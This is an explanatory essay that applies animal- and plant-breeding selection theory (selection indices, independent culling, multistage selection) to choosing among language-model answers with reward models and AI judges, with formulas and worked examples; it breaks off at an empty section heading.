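# Selecting on several imperfect reward signals: combined scores, staged selection and the lessons of breeding science

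## How breeders and AI developers select on imperfect scores

Selecting on imperfect scores means keeping the best few of many candidates based on measurements that track, more or less closely, a quality nobody can observe. Animal and plant breeders have studied this problem mathematically since the 1930s. Developers of AI language models face it whenever they have a model write several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score from an automatic judge. Both fields usually have more than one score. The selector can add the scores into one number, apply them one after another, or set a minimum for each, and the choice affects how much the selection improves quality.

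A cattle breeder who wants bulls whose calves grow fast can start with each young bull's own weight. It is cheap to record and available early, but it is only a rough guide to what he will pass on, because it depends on feed, weather and luck as well as genes. The breeder keeps the heaviest young bulls, mates them, and later keeps only those whose calves also turn out heavy. The calves' weights are a much better guide, but they arrive years later. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, a set of lecture notes on breeding theory, describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and generation length.

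In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared 113 automatic judges by using each to select among the same answers. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each judge scored all 16, and the answer it scored highest counted as the model's reply. Because the answers were the same for every judge, any difference in the results came from the judges.

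### The terms

A *candidate* is one item that may be kept or rejected, such as the bull, a crop variety or one of the 16 answers. *Target quality* is what the selector wants but cannot observe directly. A *score* is an imperfect measurement used for selection. *Accuracy* is the correlation between a score and target quality among the candidates. *Selection intensity* is how many standard deviations the selected candidates' average score is above the average for all candidates.

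In AI the score usually comes from a *reward model*, which developers train, mostly on human preferences, to predict how good an answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats this as estimating a hidden quality from noisy comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The standard assumption is that they pick the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If the first answer's reward is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance of being picked. Only differences in reward are meaningful, which is not a problem when choosing among answers to a single prompt.

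*Best-of-n* means sampling n answers and returning the one with the highest score. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models or judges whose scores are used together. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles both for choosing among finished answers and for training. A *reranking pipeline* narrows a pool of candidates with a sequence of scorers, usually starting with those that need the least compute. GEPA, a program that improves the instructions given to a language model, does this by trying each new instruction on a small batch of tasks before running the full validation.

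| Quantity | In breeding | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | animal, line or variety | sampled answer |
| Target quality | net merit, or aggregate breeding value | the answer's real quality, for example an expert's mark |
| Score | trait record | reward model's output or judge's mark |
| Accuracy | correlation between score and net merit | seldom reported as a correlation |
| Selection intensity | depends on the fraction kept | depends on n in best-of-n |
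| Combined index | selection index | weighted sum of rewards |
| Staged selection | multistage selection | reranking pipeline |
| Independent culling | independent culling levels | a cut-off on each score |
| Repeated scores of one quality | replicated plots, records on relatives | ensemble, or repeated runs of one judge |
| Next generation | offspring of the selected parents | a model trained on the selected answers |

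AI researchers mostly use "accuracy" to mean the share of comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly, rather than the correlation between score and quality. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one when used for training. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of r corresponds to ranking a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means ranking two pairs in three correctly, compared with one in two by chance.

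### The gain from one round of selection

Write Q for target quality and X for the score, and suppose that average quality rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of that line, the regression of Q on X, is

b = cov(Q, X) / var(X) = r × σ_Q / σ_X,

where r is the accuracy and the σ's are standard deviations among the candidates. Now select on X alone. The selected candidates have an average score i × σ_X above the general mean, by the definition of the intensity i. Multiply this lead by the slope and σ_X cancels:

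**gain = i × r × σ_Q**

The gain is the average target quality of the selected candidates minus that of all candidates. The score affects the gain only by determining which candidates are selected, so its units and what it measures have no separate effect.

Breeders know this as a form of the breeder's equation. Walsh starts from Jay Lush's version, R = h²S, in which S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average in a trait, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and the heritability h² is the slope that connects them. Since h is also the accuracy, meaning the correlation between an animal's own record and its breeding value (the part of its merit that it passes on), R also equals intensity times accuracy times the spread of breeding values. If breeders select on the average of an animal's siblings instead of its own record, the correlation between that average and the animal's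 breeding value replaces h. In *Multiple Trait Selection*, a chapter of a plant-breeding textbook, Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues derive the same product for a score that combines several traits.

For a large herd the intensity follows from the fraction kept: 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth, 2.06 for the top twentieth. Best-of-n keeps exactly one candidate from a small group, so its intensity is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. (Small groups give a bit less than the herd figures would suggest. The best of 20 lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, not 2.06.)

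So using a reward model with accuracy 0.5 to choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises target quality by an average of 1.766 × 0.5 = 0.88 standard deviations. If expert marks for the 16 answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the chosen answer is on average 1.3 points better than a random one. Sampling 64 answers, four times as many, lifts the gain only to 1.17 standard deviations. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from this diminishing return on extra samples. A reward model with accuracy 0.66 would achieve the 1.17 gain with the original 16 answers.

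The third factor, the spread, is easy to forget. Malik and colleagues first tried using stronger models to generate the 16 answers, but dropped them because too many of the answers were correct. The answers varied so little that selecting with even a good judge gained hardly anything, and the researchers could no longer distinguish good judges from bad ones.

The same arithmetic shows how much the winner's score overstates its quality. In the example, the chosen answer's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.88 above. Hu and Tang (2026) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites. Hu and Tang picked the best on one set of questions, then checked how much of its lead over the other rewrites remained on a separate set. Across nine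 settings, the breeder's equation with normal distributions predicted the remaining fraction with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. When only 16 questions decided the choice, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead remained.

That is good evidence that the algebra works in an AI system, but weaker evidence that it works for reward models. The errors in this experiment came from small samples of questions, while a reward model can also be wrong in the same direction every time.

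### Several qualities, or one quality scored several times

When there are several scores, they can stand in two quite different relations to what the selector wants.

In the first, each score measures a different quality, and all the qualities matter. A maize breeder wants high yield, stalks that stay upright and grain that dries in time. Beavis and colleagues define the target as a weighted sum, H = a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + …, in which each G is a candidate's genetic value for one trait and each a is the economic value of one unit of that trait. AI developers can similarly use separate reward models for different aspects of an answer. The training method *ALaRM* (2024) uses rewards for relevance and factuality, among others.

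In the second case, all the scores measure one quality and differ only in their errors. For example, breeders plant the same variety at several sites over several years. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had OpenAI's o3 model mark each mathematical proof from 0 to 7 five times and averaged the marks. Averaging raised agreement with human experts on the ranking of proofs (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) from 0.509 for a typical single run to 0.578. Under the normal assumption, that is roughly a rise in correlation from 0.72 to 0.79. The conversion is crude because the marks contain many ties, but it suggests that averaging increases the gain from selection by about a tenth.

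They then used the median mark from five such runs to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave the chosen proofs 4.14 points on average. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and the proofs chosen by a judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

The same algebra applies to both situations. Each has one target, several scores that correlate with the target and with one another, and a combined score whose accuracy goes into the gain formula. The best weights (the optimal index) also come from the same equations. But a disagreement between scores means something different in each. If a candidate does well on yield and badly on stalks, both records may be right, and somebody has to decide what upright stalks are worth. If two runs of one judge give the same proof a 2 and a 6, at least one score is wrong, and averaging them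 reduces the error without requiring a value judgment.

AI developers rarely have anything like a market price to settle the first kind of question. Malik and colleagues faced it with prompts that carry an extra constraint, such as answering without the letter u. They saw no way to tell in advance whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. They therefore took all the answers to a given prompt from the same model, to keep general quality about equal, and removed the strictest constraints.

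Many practical cases probably involve both noise and disagreement about the target. Five judges asked to rate "overall quality" may weigh clarity against correctness differently, and part of the apparent noise in their scores then comes from that disagreement.

### Where the comparison stops

Breeding theory considers both how the selected candidates differ from their generation as a whole and what their offspring inherit. Walsh stresses that even strong selection can change the next generation very little if heritability is low. Best-of-n selects among answers but has no equivalent of inheritance, because the weights of the generating model do not change. The next prompt therefore starts from the same distribution of answers as before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, adds that every answer best-of-n returns is one the base model could already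 produce.

Selection among clones is the closest equivalent in breeding to best-of-n. A grower who picks the best of 16 potato clones and plants it gets the same genes back. The relevant accuracy is therefore the correlation between the score and the candidate's own merit, rather than what it would pass on to offspring. Results about weighting scores, culling and staging within one round carry over to best-of-n, but generation length and the loss of genetic variation have no counterpart there.

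Training on the selected answers more closely resembles breeding over successive generations. Developers sample answers, keep those that a reward model ranks highest, and train on them. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to reproduce its own best-of-n distribution directly. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of highly rewarded answers step by step, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for this process. The equation is evolutionary biology's general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait.

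There is little evidence of heredity when a model is shown its earlier winners and asked for something better, though this also resembles breeding. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) compared such a loop with fresh sampling for finding scientific equations. The loop and fresh sampling each solved 16 problems, with median errors of 0.045 and 0.049 respectively. The loop's median error rose to 0.200 when the prompt included several good parents and told the model to combine their best parts.

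The normal curve is a further simplification. Many AI tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, which limits how much selection can gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if a model is right one time in ten, 50 samples contain at least one right answer with probability 99.5%. A perfect judge would gain almost nothing from a 51st sample, whereas the expected maximum of normal draws keeps rising with more draws.

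The breeding and AI literatures rarely cite each other. Two exceptions are Hu and Tang, who credit the breeder's equation to Lush and to Falconer and Mackay, and Soubki and colleagues. No published study seems to apply selection-index theory, which covers selection on several scores, directly to reward models. The implications of breeding theory for a set of reward models are therefore derived from the theory, and experiments on AI systems are needed to test whether they hold.

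## The case for one combined score

Breeders who favour a combined index often begin by arguing that cut-offs reject valuable animals. A cow with outstanding milk yield and slightly weak feet may be worth more than a cow that is passable at everything, yet a minimum standard for feet rejects her, while an index can keep her. Céron-Rojas and Crossa (2018) write in *Linear Selection Indices in Modern Plant Breeding* that one of the method's main characteristics is that extra merit in one trait can make up for slight defects in another. To trade traits off like this, a breeder needs a weight for each one. The theory provides these weights, which depend on both what each trait is worth and how well the records measure it.

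### The weights

Early in the twentieth century, Pearl and Surface combined several traits into one number, using constants they chose themselves. In 1936 H. Fairfield Smith worked out which constants give plant breeders the largest gain, and in 1943 L. N. Hazel did the same for farm animals. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa regard most later indices as variants of this theory.

The index is a weighted sum of the scores, I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and it should predict the target H, the value-weighted sum of the true qualities. Three things determine the weights:

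- P is the table of variances and covariances of the scores. Its diagonal shows how much each score varies among the candidates, errors included, and the other entries show how far each pair of scores rises and falls together. The breeder can compute P directly from the records.
- G is the table of covariances between the scores and the true qualities. Breeders assume that errors are unrelated to genes, so for them G contains just the variances and covariances of the genetic values. They estimate it from the resemblance between relatives. An AI developer would need trustworthy expert marks for a sample of answers.
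- a is the list of values, one for each quality. *The Selection Index*, a later review that Hazel co-wrote, recommends basing each value on how much the cost of a unit of output changes when that trait changes and the others stay put. The values differ between markets, and between breeds that play different roles in crossing.

Of the three factors in the gain formula, the weights affect only the accuracy, so the best weights are the ones that maximise it:

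r = b′Ga / (σ_H × √(b′Pb)).

Here b′Ga is the covariance of the index with the target, σ_H is the target's standard deviation and b′Pb is the variance of the index. (The prime turns a column into a row, so that the products come out as single numbers.) Doubling every weight leaves r unchanged, which means that only the ratios between weights matter. Setting the derivative of log r to zero gives

Ga / (b′Ga) = Pb / (b′Pb).

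Both denominators are single numbers, so Pb has to be proportional to Ga. Taking the constant as 1,

**Pb = Ga, and therefore b = P⁻¹Ga.**

The product Ga gives the covariance of each score with the target. Multiplying it by P⁻¹ gives less weight to scores whose variance is large relative to that covariance, and corrects for correlation between scores. Beavis and colleagues get the same equations by minimising the average squared difference between the index and the target. They also cite a 1962 proof by Williams that the weights with the highest accuracy give the highest chance of selecting correctly.

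If the traits are uncorrelated, each weight is the trait's value times its heritability. When two such traits are worth the same per unit but have heritabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first gets twice the weight, because an observed difference in the second is more likely to be noise.

Adding a score to an index can improve selection even when that score contains no information about the target. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) discusses using a second trait only to correct the first for the effects of the environment. If the two traits are genetically unrelated but their records correlate at ρ, the correction multiplies the gain by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is a 15% increase when the correlation is 0.5. The same algebra would apply to a reward model that gives longer answers higher rewards. If length is unrelated to quality in some set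 of answers but correlates at 0.5 with the reward, the best index subtracts half a standard deviation of reward for each standard deviation of extra length.

A breeder can predict each true quality from all the scores before applying the values in a. Multiplying each prediction by its value and adding the results gives the same ranking as using the values from the start. Smith and Hazel both missed this, as the geneticist Daniel Gianola points out in a foreword to Céron-Rojas and Crossa's book. It seems useful for AI, where people are likely to disagree about values, because a developer could predict correctness and clarity once for each answer and let different users weight them differently.

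### Two judges of one quality

Suppose that the quality of answers has a variance of 1, and that two judges score them. Each judge's score is the true quality plus an error, which has a variance of 1 for judge A and 3 for judge B. The errors are independent of quality and of each other.

A's scores then have variance 2, B's have variance 4, and the covariance between the two is 1, which comes entirely from the quality they both measure. Each score also has a covariance of 1 with quality. The equations Pb = Ga become

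2b_A + b_B = 1
b_A + 4b_B = 1,

with the solution b_A = 3/7 and b_B = 1/7. Judge A should count three times as much as judge B, the inverse of the ratio of their error variances.

| Score used for ranking | Accuracy | Gain from the best of 16, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judge B alone | 0.500 | 0.88 |
| Judge A alone | 0.707 | 1.25 |
| Plain average of A and B | 0.707 | 1.25 |
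| A and B weighted 3:1 | 0.756 | 1.33 |

The plain average is no better than judge A alone, because its error variance is (1 + 3)/4 = 1, the same as A's. If B were any noisier, the average would be worse than A alone. With the 3:1 weights, the error variance falls to 0.75. As long as the weights are right, adding a judge can't lower the accuracy, because a useless judge gets a weight of zero.

Beavis and colleagues give a formula, due to Cunningham, for how much gain an index loses when the breeder drops one score and recomputes the other weights. Here, dropping judge B reduces the gain by 6% and dropping judge A reduces it by 34%. A developer who knows P and G can therefore work out what each judge contributes without rerunning the selection.

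### Cochran's proof

Smith assumed normal distributions and found the best weights for a weighted sum. His result left open whether a different kind of rule, such as a set of cut-offs, could beat every weighted sum. In 1951 the statistician William Cochran showed what the best possible rule is, without assuming normal distributions.

A candidate's expected quality given all its scores, η, is the average true quality of all candidates with exactly those scores. A selector who sees only the scores can't distinguish between candidates with identical scores. So whatever rule the selector uses, the average true quality of the selected group is, in expectation, the group's average η.

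Suppose the selector must keep a tenth of the candidates and keeps those with the highest expected quality, η. Let t be the lowest η among them. Any other rule that keeps a tenth replaces some of these candidates with the same number of others. Each candidate dropped has an η of at least t, and each one added has an η of at most t, so the exchange can't raise the average η. The same holds for any other fraction, so ranking on η gives the selected group the highest possible average expected quality.

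In best-of-n, the expected quality of the answer returned is its η, so returning the answer with the highest η maximizes expected quality.

This proof covers independent culling, so culling can at best match ranking on η. If quality and scores are jointly normal, η is a linear function of the scores, and ranking on it is the same as ranking on Smith's index. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, credit Cochran with first recognising the index as the best linear predictor of merit.

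Without normality, the best rule may still be to rank candidates on a single number, but that number may not be a weighted sum. For example, if code is worthless unless it runs, its expected quality is roughly the chance that it runs times its expected quality if it does. Ranking on that product puts a well-written program that almost certainly crashes near the bottom. A combined score can therefore handle many of the cases people use to argue for cut-offs, but it is then no longer a simple weighted sum, and Smith's equation for the weights no longer applies.

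Gianola calls the linear definition of merit "somewhat naïve" for a related reason: it cannot represent diminishing returns, or a trait whose value depends on the level of another. When merit is nonlinear, uncertainty about a candidate can also affect its expected merit. Suppose merit is g − kg², with k > 0, so that each further unit of the quality g adds less than the one before. If ĝ is the predicted quality and C is the variance of the prediction's error, expected merit is ĝ − k(ĝ² + C). Two candidates with the same prediction would tie in a linear index, but here the one with the larger error variance should rank lower.

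### How much the index gains over culling

The index is provably never worse than the other methods, and breeders spent two decades studying how much better it is. In 1942, Hazel and Lush compared it with independent culling and with tandem selection, in which the breeder improves one trait for some generations and then turns to the next. For uncorrelated traits of equal heritability, value and variance, the index performed best, followed by culling and then tandem selection.

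The advantage of a combined score over separate cut-offs grows with the number of scores. To keep a tenth of the candidates using two uncorrelated scores, each cut-off has to let through 32% of them; with ten scores, it has to let through 79%. A candidate then survives by avoiding the bottom fifth on every score, and gets no credit for excelling on any of them. Selecting on a combined index gains 10% more than culling by separate cut-offs with two such scores, 31% more with five and 55% more with ten.

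Young extended the comparison to traits that are correlated or differ in importance. Importance here means a trait's value times its heritability times the standard deviation of its records. When the traits are uncorrelated, this equals the gain from selecting on that trait alone at an intensity of 1. The comparison uses the best possible cut-offs for the culling method in every case.

| Two traits | Index's extra gain over culling, half kept | One tenth kept |
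|---|---|---|
| Equal importance, scores correlate at −0.5 | 43% | 22% |
| Equal importance, uncorrelated | 18% | 10% |
| Equal importance, scores correlate at 0.3 | 9% | 7% |
| Equal importance, scores correlate at 0.5 | 5% | 3% |
| One trait twice as important, uncorrelated | 9% | 7% |
| One trait three times as important, uncorrelated | 5% | 5% |
| One trait four times as important, uncorrelated | 3% | 3% |

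A negative correlation makes culling less effective because few candidates do well on both scores. To keep a tenth of the candidates, the breeder has to set both cut-offs low, which weakens selection. Stricter selection narrows the gap between culling and a combined score. Extreme scores are so rare in a normal distribution that most candidates with a very high total have two high scores rather than one extreme score, so cut-offs would pass many of the same candidates.

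When one trait is much more important than the other, the best culling scheme selects almost entirely on that trait. With one trait three times as important and a tenth of candidates kept, the optimal cut-offs pass 11% on the main trait and 91% on the lesser one. The index still makes some use of the lesser trait, but this adds little. Young therefore concludes that the choice of method matters only when the traits are about equally important, and that under strict selection culling may be the better choice even for negatively correlated traits, because it is simpler to carry out.

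Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, derived the gains for any number of traits with any correlations. In this version, the relevant quantity for each trait is the covariance between its true value and the target. The index also has a practical advantage, because one matrix equation gives its weights for any number of traits. For culling on more than two traits, Finney knew of no way to find the best cut-offs except numerical trial and error.

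These are all calculations, but breeders have also tested the methods on living populations. Sen and Robertson (1964) selected fruit flies for two characters, and Elgin and colleagues (1970) selected alfalfa for five traits. The results broadly supported the index, but experiments like these give little information about the exact margins. With two equal and uncorrelated traits, the index should beat tandem selection by 41% per generation, which a modest experiment might detect, but random differences between breeding lines can easily hide a 10% lead over culling.

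When two traits are equally important, Young's comparison depends on the correlation between their scores, not between the true qualities. His figures therefore also apply to two equally good judges of a single quality, whose scores will normally correlate positively. If each judge's error variance equals the variance of quality, their scores correlate at 0.5, and keeping the top tenth by combined score gains only 3% more than keeping a tenth with a pair of well-placed cut-offs. Breeding theory predicts that the combined score will have a large advantage when the scores measure conflicting qualities, such as thoroughness and brevity, but nobody seems to have measured this with reward models.

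Culling can reject every candidate, which is rarely a problem for a breeder with a large herd but is a common one in best-of-n sampling. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers per prompt and sets cut-offs that pass one answer in 16 on average. If the answers pass or fail independently, no answer survives for 36% of prompts. The developer needs a second rule for those prompts, and a combined score is an obvious candidate because it always ranks some answer highest.

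### Averages and rubrics in AI

AI developers mostly combine scores without estimating P or G, but their usual methods are special cases of the index. When several reward models are equally accurate and every pair correlates equally, b = P⁻¹Ga gives them all the same weight, so a plain average is the optimal index. Repeated runs of one judge meet this condition almost automatically, so Ma and colleagues, who averaged five marks from the same model for each proof, had no reason to look for better weights. Different reward models meet it only by chance, and the two-judge example shows how averaging a good judge with a bad one can go wrong.

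Averages also bring in less than the simple example promises if the judges make the same mistakes.

Rubrics come closer to Smith's target, a sum of separate qualities multiplied by their values. In *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria for judging the answers and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar weighted criteria to train models. One version adds up the weighted criteria, while another gives the judging model the whole list and asks for one overall score, which in effect leaves the judging model to estimate η.

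The points in a rubric are values, and adding them up uses those values, a, as the index weights, b. Breeders call this the base index. Beavis and colleagues consider simplicity its most important attribute, since it requires no estimates of genetic quantities. It is optimal if the criteria are uncorrelated and the judge assesses all of them equally reliably. Otherwise it gives too much weight to criteria the judge can't assess well. In the earlier example with heritabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, equal weights produce 5% less gain than the 2:1 weights. When a tenth of the candidates are kept, the best index in that example produces only 7% more gain than the best culling scheme, so ignoring reliability loses most of that advantage.

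A rubric's author could correct for this with fairly little work. Experts would check each criterion on a sample of answers to find out how reliably the automatic judge scores it. The points would stay the same, to show how much each criterion matters, and the author would calculate the ranking weights from the points and the reliabilities together.

### What the proof assumes

Cochran's result is a theorem, so an opponent has to dispute its assumptions or their relevance.

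The theorem assumes that every score is available for every candidate, as do Beavis and colleagues when they derive the weights. Animal breeders seldom have equal records on all their animals, and C. R. Henderson later showed that they can still rank animals by expected merit, using whatever records each one has. In the two-judge example, suppose one answer has only a score from judge A, 1.6 above average, and another has scores from both judges, each 1.5 above average. The first has an expected quality of 1.6 × 1/2 = 0.80 and the second 1.5 × 4/7 = 0.86. The second should rank higher despite its lower raw average, because two judges agree on it. But the theorem takes the available scores as given and can't be used to decide which scores are worth collecting. The argument for selecting in stages starts from that decision.

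It also assumes that the selector knows the expected quality. In practice breeders put estimates of P, G and a into the formula, and an index with estimated weights can perform worse than simpler rules. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa add that breeders rarely know the economic values as fixed constants, although most of the theory assumes they do. For reward models, the estimate of G is probably the weakest. A developer can compute P from any large batch of scored answers, but estimating G requires knowing the true quality of at least some of them.

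The case for one combined score holds when the aim is the highest mean, as it is in Cochran's problem. A selector who would give up some average quality to avoid a rare disaster has a different aim. Finney, who otherwise extends the case for the index, grants that culling may work better when the breeder wants to keep the chance small that certain traits fall below set limits.

Finally, the proof covers only one round of selection. Selection lowers the variance of every trait correlated with the index, changes the covariances between traits, and skews distributions that began as normal. Finney warns that formulas based on normality will then usually overestimate further gains, and that these complications can build up quickly when a breeder keeps less than a tenth of each generation. Best-of-n avoids this problem because each prompt starts from the same model, but a developer who repeatedly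 trains on the selected answers has to re-estimate P and G as the model changes.

The best rule for one round of selection may not be the best over many. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa cite a 1995 study by Jeyaruban and colleagues that compared selection indices with best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which estimates each animal's breeding value from its relatives' records as well as its own. The indices achieved 94.5% to 99.4% of the response achieved with BLUP. But BLUP also produced more inbreeding, which Jeyaruban and colleagues thought could offset any advantage it had.

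## The case for selecting in stages

Before ranking candidates, a breeder has to decide which scores to pay for, and for which animals. *Optimising multistage dairy cattle breeding schemes including genomic selection* (Börner and Reinsch, 2012) models a Holstein programme with 500 male calves to choose from each year. The parents' records are available when a calf is born, and a DNA test costs at most €400. The most accurate score, the milk yield of a bull's daughters, costs about €14,400 per bull because the breeder has to buy the bull, keep it for over four years and compensate farmers for using its semen. Getting this score for all 500 would cost €7.2 million a year, ten times the programme's budget. It would also lengthen the generation interval for the sires of bulls from 23 to 71 months.

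Most of that money would go on bulls the breeder could have rejected at birth. In staged selection, the breeder rejects those bulls on their early scores and pays for later scores only for the survivors. Early culling also frees space. Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa (2019), in *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, point out that with fixed facilities a breeder can then start with more young animals, which raises selection intensity.

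Börner and Reinsch searched about 60,000 schemes for each of 975 combinations of price and accuracy for the DNA test, all under the same budget limit. Whenever the test's accuracy was at least 0.45, the scheme with the highest gain per year selected the sires of cows in two stages, first on their parents' records and then on the DNA test. When the test was less accurate, adding their daughters' records as a third stage usually increased the gain.

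AI developers have similar reasons to work in stages. Comparing every pair among 16 attempts at a task takes 120 comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a tournament that needs fewer. It ranks all the attempts in a quick first pass, then uses the remaining comparisons on matches involving the top few. Staging can also save a lot of money when the judges differ in price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheap judge with an expensive fallback cost 16% to 48% as much as the expensive judge alone on six test panels, and was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate.

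### The gain from two cuts

In the same 1951 paper as his proof, Cochran worked out the gain from selecting twice. Candidates whose first score is above a cut-off c₁ go on to the second stage. There the selector ranks them on a second number, which may be a new score or an index of all the scores so far, and keeps those above c₂. Both cut-offs are in standard deviations above the mean of all the original candidates. If everything is jointly normal,

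**gain = σ_Q × [r₁ × z(c₁) × A₁ + r₂ × z(c₂) × A₂] / p**

- p is the fraction of the original candidates that passes both cuts.
- r₁ and r₂ are the accuracies of the two ranking numbers among all the original candidates.
- z(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, which measures how densely candidates are packed around the cut-off.
- A₁ is the share of candidates exactly at the first cut-off that would pass the second. A₂ is the share of candidates exactly at the second cut-off that would pass the first.

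If ρ is the correlation between the two ranking numbers, A₁ is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds (c₂ − ρc₁)/√(1 − ρ²). Swapping c₁ and c₂ gives A₂. When the second number is the best index of all the scores so far, ρ is r₁/r₂.

Without a first cut, z(c₁) is zero and A₂ is 1, so the gain is σ_Q × r₂ × z(c₂)/p. This is the familiar formula for one round of selection, with z(c₂)/p as the selection intensity. With two cuts, each contributes in the same way, but its contribution is scaled by the share of candidates at its cut-off that also pass the other cut. Plant breeders still use a formula of this form for two simultaneous cut-offs, for example in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*.

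Suppose a breeder wants to choose ten of 240 new varieties and has 240 plots a year for two years. The error variance of a single plot equals the genetic variance. In the first year each variety gets one plot, and the breeder keeps the best 48. In the second year each of these gets five plots, and the breeder keeps the ten with the highest averages over all six plots. Here r₁ is 0.707, r₂ is 0.926 and ρ is 0.764. The cut-offs are 0.84 and 1.66, with z values of 0.280 and 0.101, and A₁ and A₂ are 0.058 and 0.744. The two terms in the bracket are 0.0115 and 0.0696, and dividing their sum by p = 1/24 gives a gain of 1.95 genetic standard deviations.

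The small A₁ means that a variety at the first cut-off has only a 6% chance of making the final ten, so the breeder loses little by setting the cut-off there.

### Cochran's crop trial

Cochran used the formula to compare the best two-stage plan with testing every variety in both years and selecting once at the end. He considered a trial of this kind, in which the breeder keeps one variety in 24 and has the same number of plots each year. The first and last rows of the table below are his, and the rows between them follow from the formula.

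| Plan | Gain when plot error variance equals genetic variance | Gain when it is 15 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| All varieties tested in both years, one selection | 1.745 | 0.733 |
| A fifth kept after year one, one plot each in year two | 1.740 | 0.716 |
| A fifth kept after year one, five plots each in year two | 1.947 | 1.022 |
| The same, but ranking on year two alone | 1.937 | 1.009 |
| Best two-stage plan | 1.947 | 1.035 |

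In the second row, rejecting four-fifths of the varieties after one plot each reduces the gain by 0.3% when plots are fairly reliable and by 2.3% when they are very noisy. It also frees 80% of the second year's plots. Using those plots to test the survivors better more than makes up for the loss, so the best two-stage plan gains 12% more than a single selection when plots are fairly reliable and 41% more when they are very noisy.

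The advantage is larger when plots are noisy. If one plot is a good guide to the variety, five more can't improve the ranking much. Cochran found that keeping about a fifth at each stage was close to the best plan across the range of error variances he tried, which helps a breeder who doesn't know the error variance well.

This comparison, made at equal expense, does not contradict the proof that a combined index is the best way to rank, because both plans rank on an index at the end. The staged plan has six plots for each remaining variety, compared with two for each variety in the single selection.

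A developer who runs an AI judge repeatedly faces the same choice. With 24 answers and 48 runs, the developer could give each answer two runs, or give each answer one run and use the other 24 on the best five. Breeding theory predicts that the second plan will do better, by roughly the margins in the table, if the errors of different runs are independent. They don't seem to have been independent in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where averaging five runs raised the correlation with expert marks from 0.72 to only 0.79. With independent errors it should have reached about 0.92, though ties and errors in the expert marks may explain part of the shortfall. At that rate, the staged plan could gain at most about 4% over two runs for every answer, so a developer would probably do better to spend the savings on a different and more accurate judge.

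### Why the second stage should keep the first scores

The best second-stage rule uses both scores, with the same weights they would have had without the first cut. This is true even though all the survivors did well on the first score and the second score is usually better.

This is because the first cut depends only on the first score. Candidates with the same pair of scores either all survive or are all removed, so the cut doesn't change the average quality of any such group that survives. The expected quality given both scores, η, is therefore the same function among the survivors as among all candidates. By Cochran's earlier argument, ranking the survivors on η gives the highest average quality, and under normality η is the ordinary index.

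The cut changes both P and G in the matrix equation, but the changes cancel, so P⁻¹Ga stays the same. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa write the whole procedure as a series of such predictions, first the expected merit given the first set of scores, then given the first two sets, and so on. S. S. Y. Young called this the part and whole index, because the index uses only some of the scores until the last stage.

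In the earlier example, the best weights were 3/7 for judge A and 1/7 for judge B. Suppose B takes little compute and makes the first cut. B scores one surviving answer 3 points above average, and A scores it 1 point above. Another answer gets 0.5 above average from B and 1.5 from A. A pipeline that uses only A's scores in the second stage returns the second answer, even though using both scores gives the first an expected quality of 0.86 and the second 0.71.

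The loss from such mistakes depends on how accurate the second score is compared with the first. In the crop trial the loss is about 1% or less, because the second year has five times as many plots. If each survivor instead gets only one plot in the second year, dropping the first year's result reduces the gain by about 5%, from 1.740 to 1.662 in the less noisy case. Keeping the first score requires no new measurement, but a developer with a very accurate final judge can reasonably drop it because the loss is so small.

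The argument fails if someone rejects candidates based on information they don't record. If an engineer removes some answers because they look odd, two answers with the same scores may no longer have the same chance of surviving, and the original weights may be wrong for the answers that remain.

### What the first cut does to the survivors

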